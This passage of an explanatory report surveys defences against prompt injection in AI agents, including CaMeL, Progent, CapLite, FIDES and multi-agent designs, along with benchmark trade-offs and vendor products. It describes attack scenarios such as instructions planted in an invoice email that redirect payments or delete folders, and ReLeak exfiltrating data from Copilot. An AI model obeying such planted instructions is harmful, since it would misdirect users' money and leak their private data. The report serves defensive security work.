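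Under this ceiling, the assistant could not pay the supplier's invoice, because the mailbox already gives it untrusted text and private data, and paying would also require the ability to make changes. Giving up access to the mailbox wouldn't help, because the model has already read the email. The manager would have to start a new session and type in the account number and amount.

The main objection to the rule is that useful assistants often need all three properties, even for routine requests such as paying an invoice. Noyan describes another case, in which a security assistant looks up a new software flaw on the web and checks whether the company's own systems use the affected code. Kim and colleagues see a general trade-off, since the flexibility that makes an agent useful also gives attackers more ways in. The rule still helps a company find the tasks that need supervision, even if there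 are many of them.

Following the rule does not make an assistant safe, because a planted instruction to delete a folder needs only two of the three properties.

Dividing a task between agents can also hide the problem. Suppose one agent reads invoices and writes a payment list, and another pays everything on the list without seeing an email. Each agent has two properties, but a false account number still passes from the first to the second. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that companies should therefore assess what connected agents can do together, not just each agent's permissions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* extends CaMeL to several agents, so that text from outside remains untrusted when one agent passes it to another.

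### Security against task completion

Xu and colleagues tested several of these designs on the same models and tasks, so their figures are easier to compare than those the developers reported. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model processes, and customers often pay per token.

| Defence | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Tasks completed with no attack | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
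| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

The designs that stopped nearly every attack also completed less than half as many tasks as the undefended models. The test counted CapLite's requests for confirmation as failures, which understates how useful the design would be with a person present. But those requests account for only 8–12% of its failures, and poor planning by the models caused many more.

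*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) first tested a recent model without a defence against selected attacks from existing benchmarks, and none succeeded. In newly generated cases, 17.5% of the attacks succeeded. CaMeL reduced that to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of the tasks. A defence that looks for planted instructions let 7.5% of attacks succeed and completed 90% of the tasks. All of these percentages are multiples of 2.5, so there may have been only 40 cases, and the two defences would then differ by two successful attacks.

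Given those figures, many companies would choose the detector, even though it is weak against reworded attacks. Under CaMeL, rewording an attack does not add a step to the program, but a badly written rule can still let a harmful payment through.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing assistants by how many benchmark tasks they complete understates the value of designs like FIDES. An undefended assistant completes more tasks partly because the benchmark lets it act without asking. In practice, makers often require a person to approve actions with consequences, so a fairer comparison would count how many approvals each design needs.

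By that measure, labels saved work on AgentDojo, where a basic labelling system needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals without completing fewer tasks. Prudentia, an assistant that takes the rules into account when planning, needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than existing designs. It also completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES when nobody was available to approve actions.

Part of the reduction in approvals comes from letting a user vouch for a whole document. If a trusted colleague's email lists ten jobs, the manager can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. This would allow the finance director's request to go ahead. But if someone had planted an eleventh job in that email, the manager's approval would cover it too. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in harmless tasks and assumed that people would grant them, so their results don't show how often a person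 would notice the planted job.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that researchers have no agreed way to score these systems. It recommends measuring the actions a system wrongly blocks, the delay it adds and the burden it puts on users, as well as the attacks it prevents.

### What has reached products

Vendors' documents describe parts of these designs. The value limits in OpenAI's workspace agents resemble handwritten Progent rules, and a limit that restricted payments to accounts on the company's supplier list would stop the fraudulent invoice. Ordinary software also makes the decision in Claude Code's check on GitHub requests.

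Other products rely on the user's approval. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of GitHub Copilot Chat in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, which can read without asking but needs approval for other tool calls. This limits what a deceived model can do alone, but the software doesn't track which text influenced the request.

Developers who build their own assistants may get less protection by default. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common toolkits for building agents. The toolkits let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default they did not check whether each call was authorised. An agent with a payment tool could therefore make any payment the tool accepted. Shi and colleagues have connected Progent to two such toolkits, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, with few code changes, but this does not show that either maker has adopted it.

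Microsoft has published code and a tutorial for FIDES. The company's researchers described the design in May 2025, but more than a year later ReLeak still got private data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot. Either Copilot did not use labels of this kind at the time, or the labels did not cover the routes that ReLeak used.
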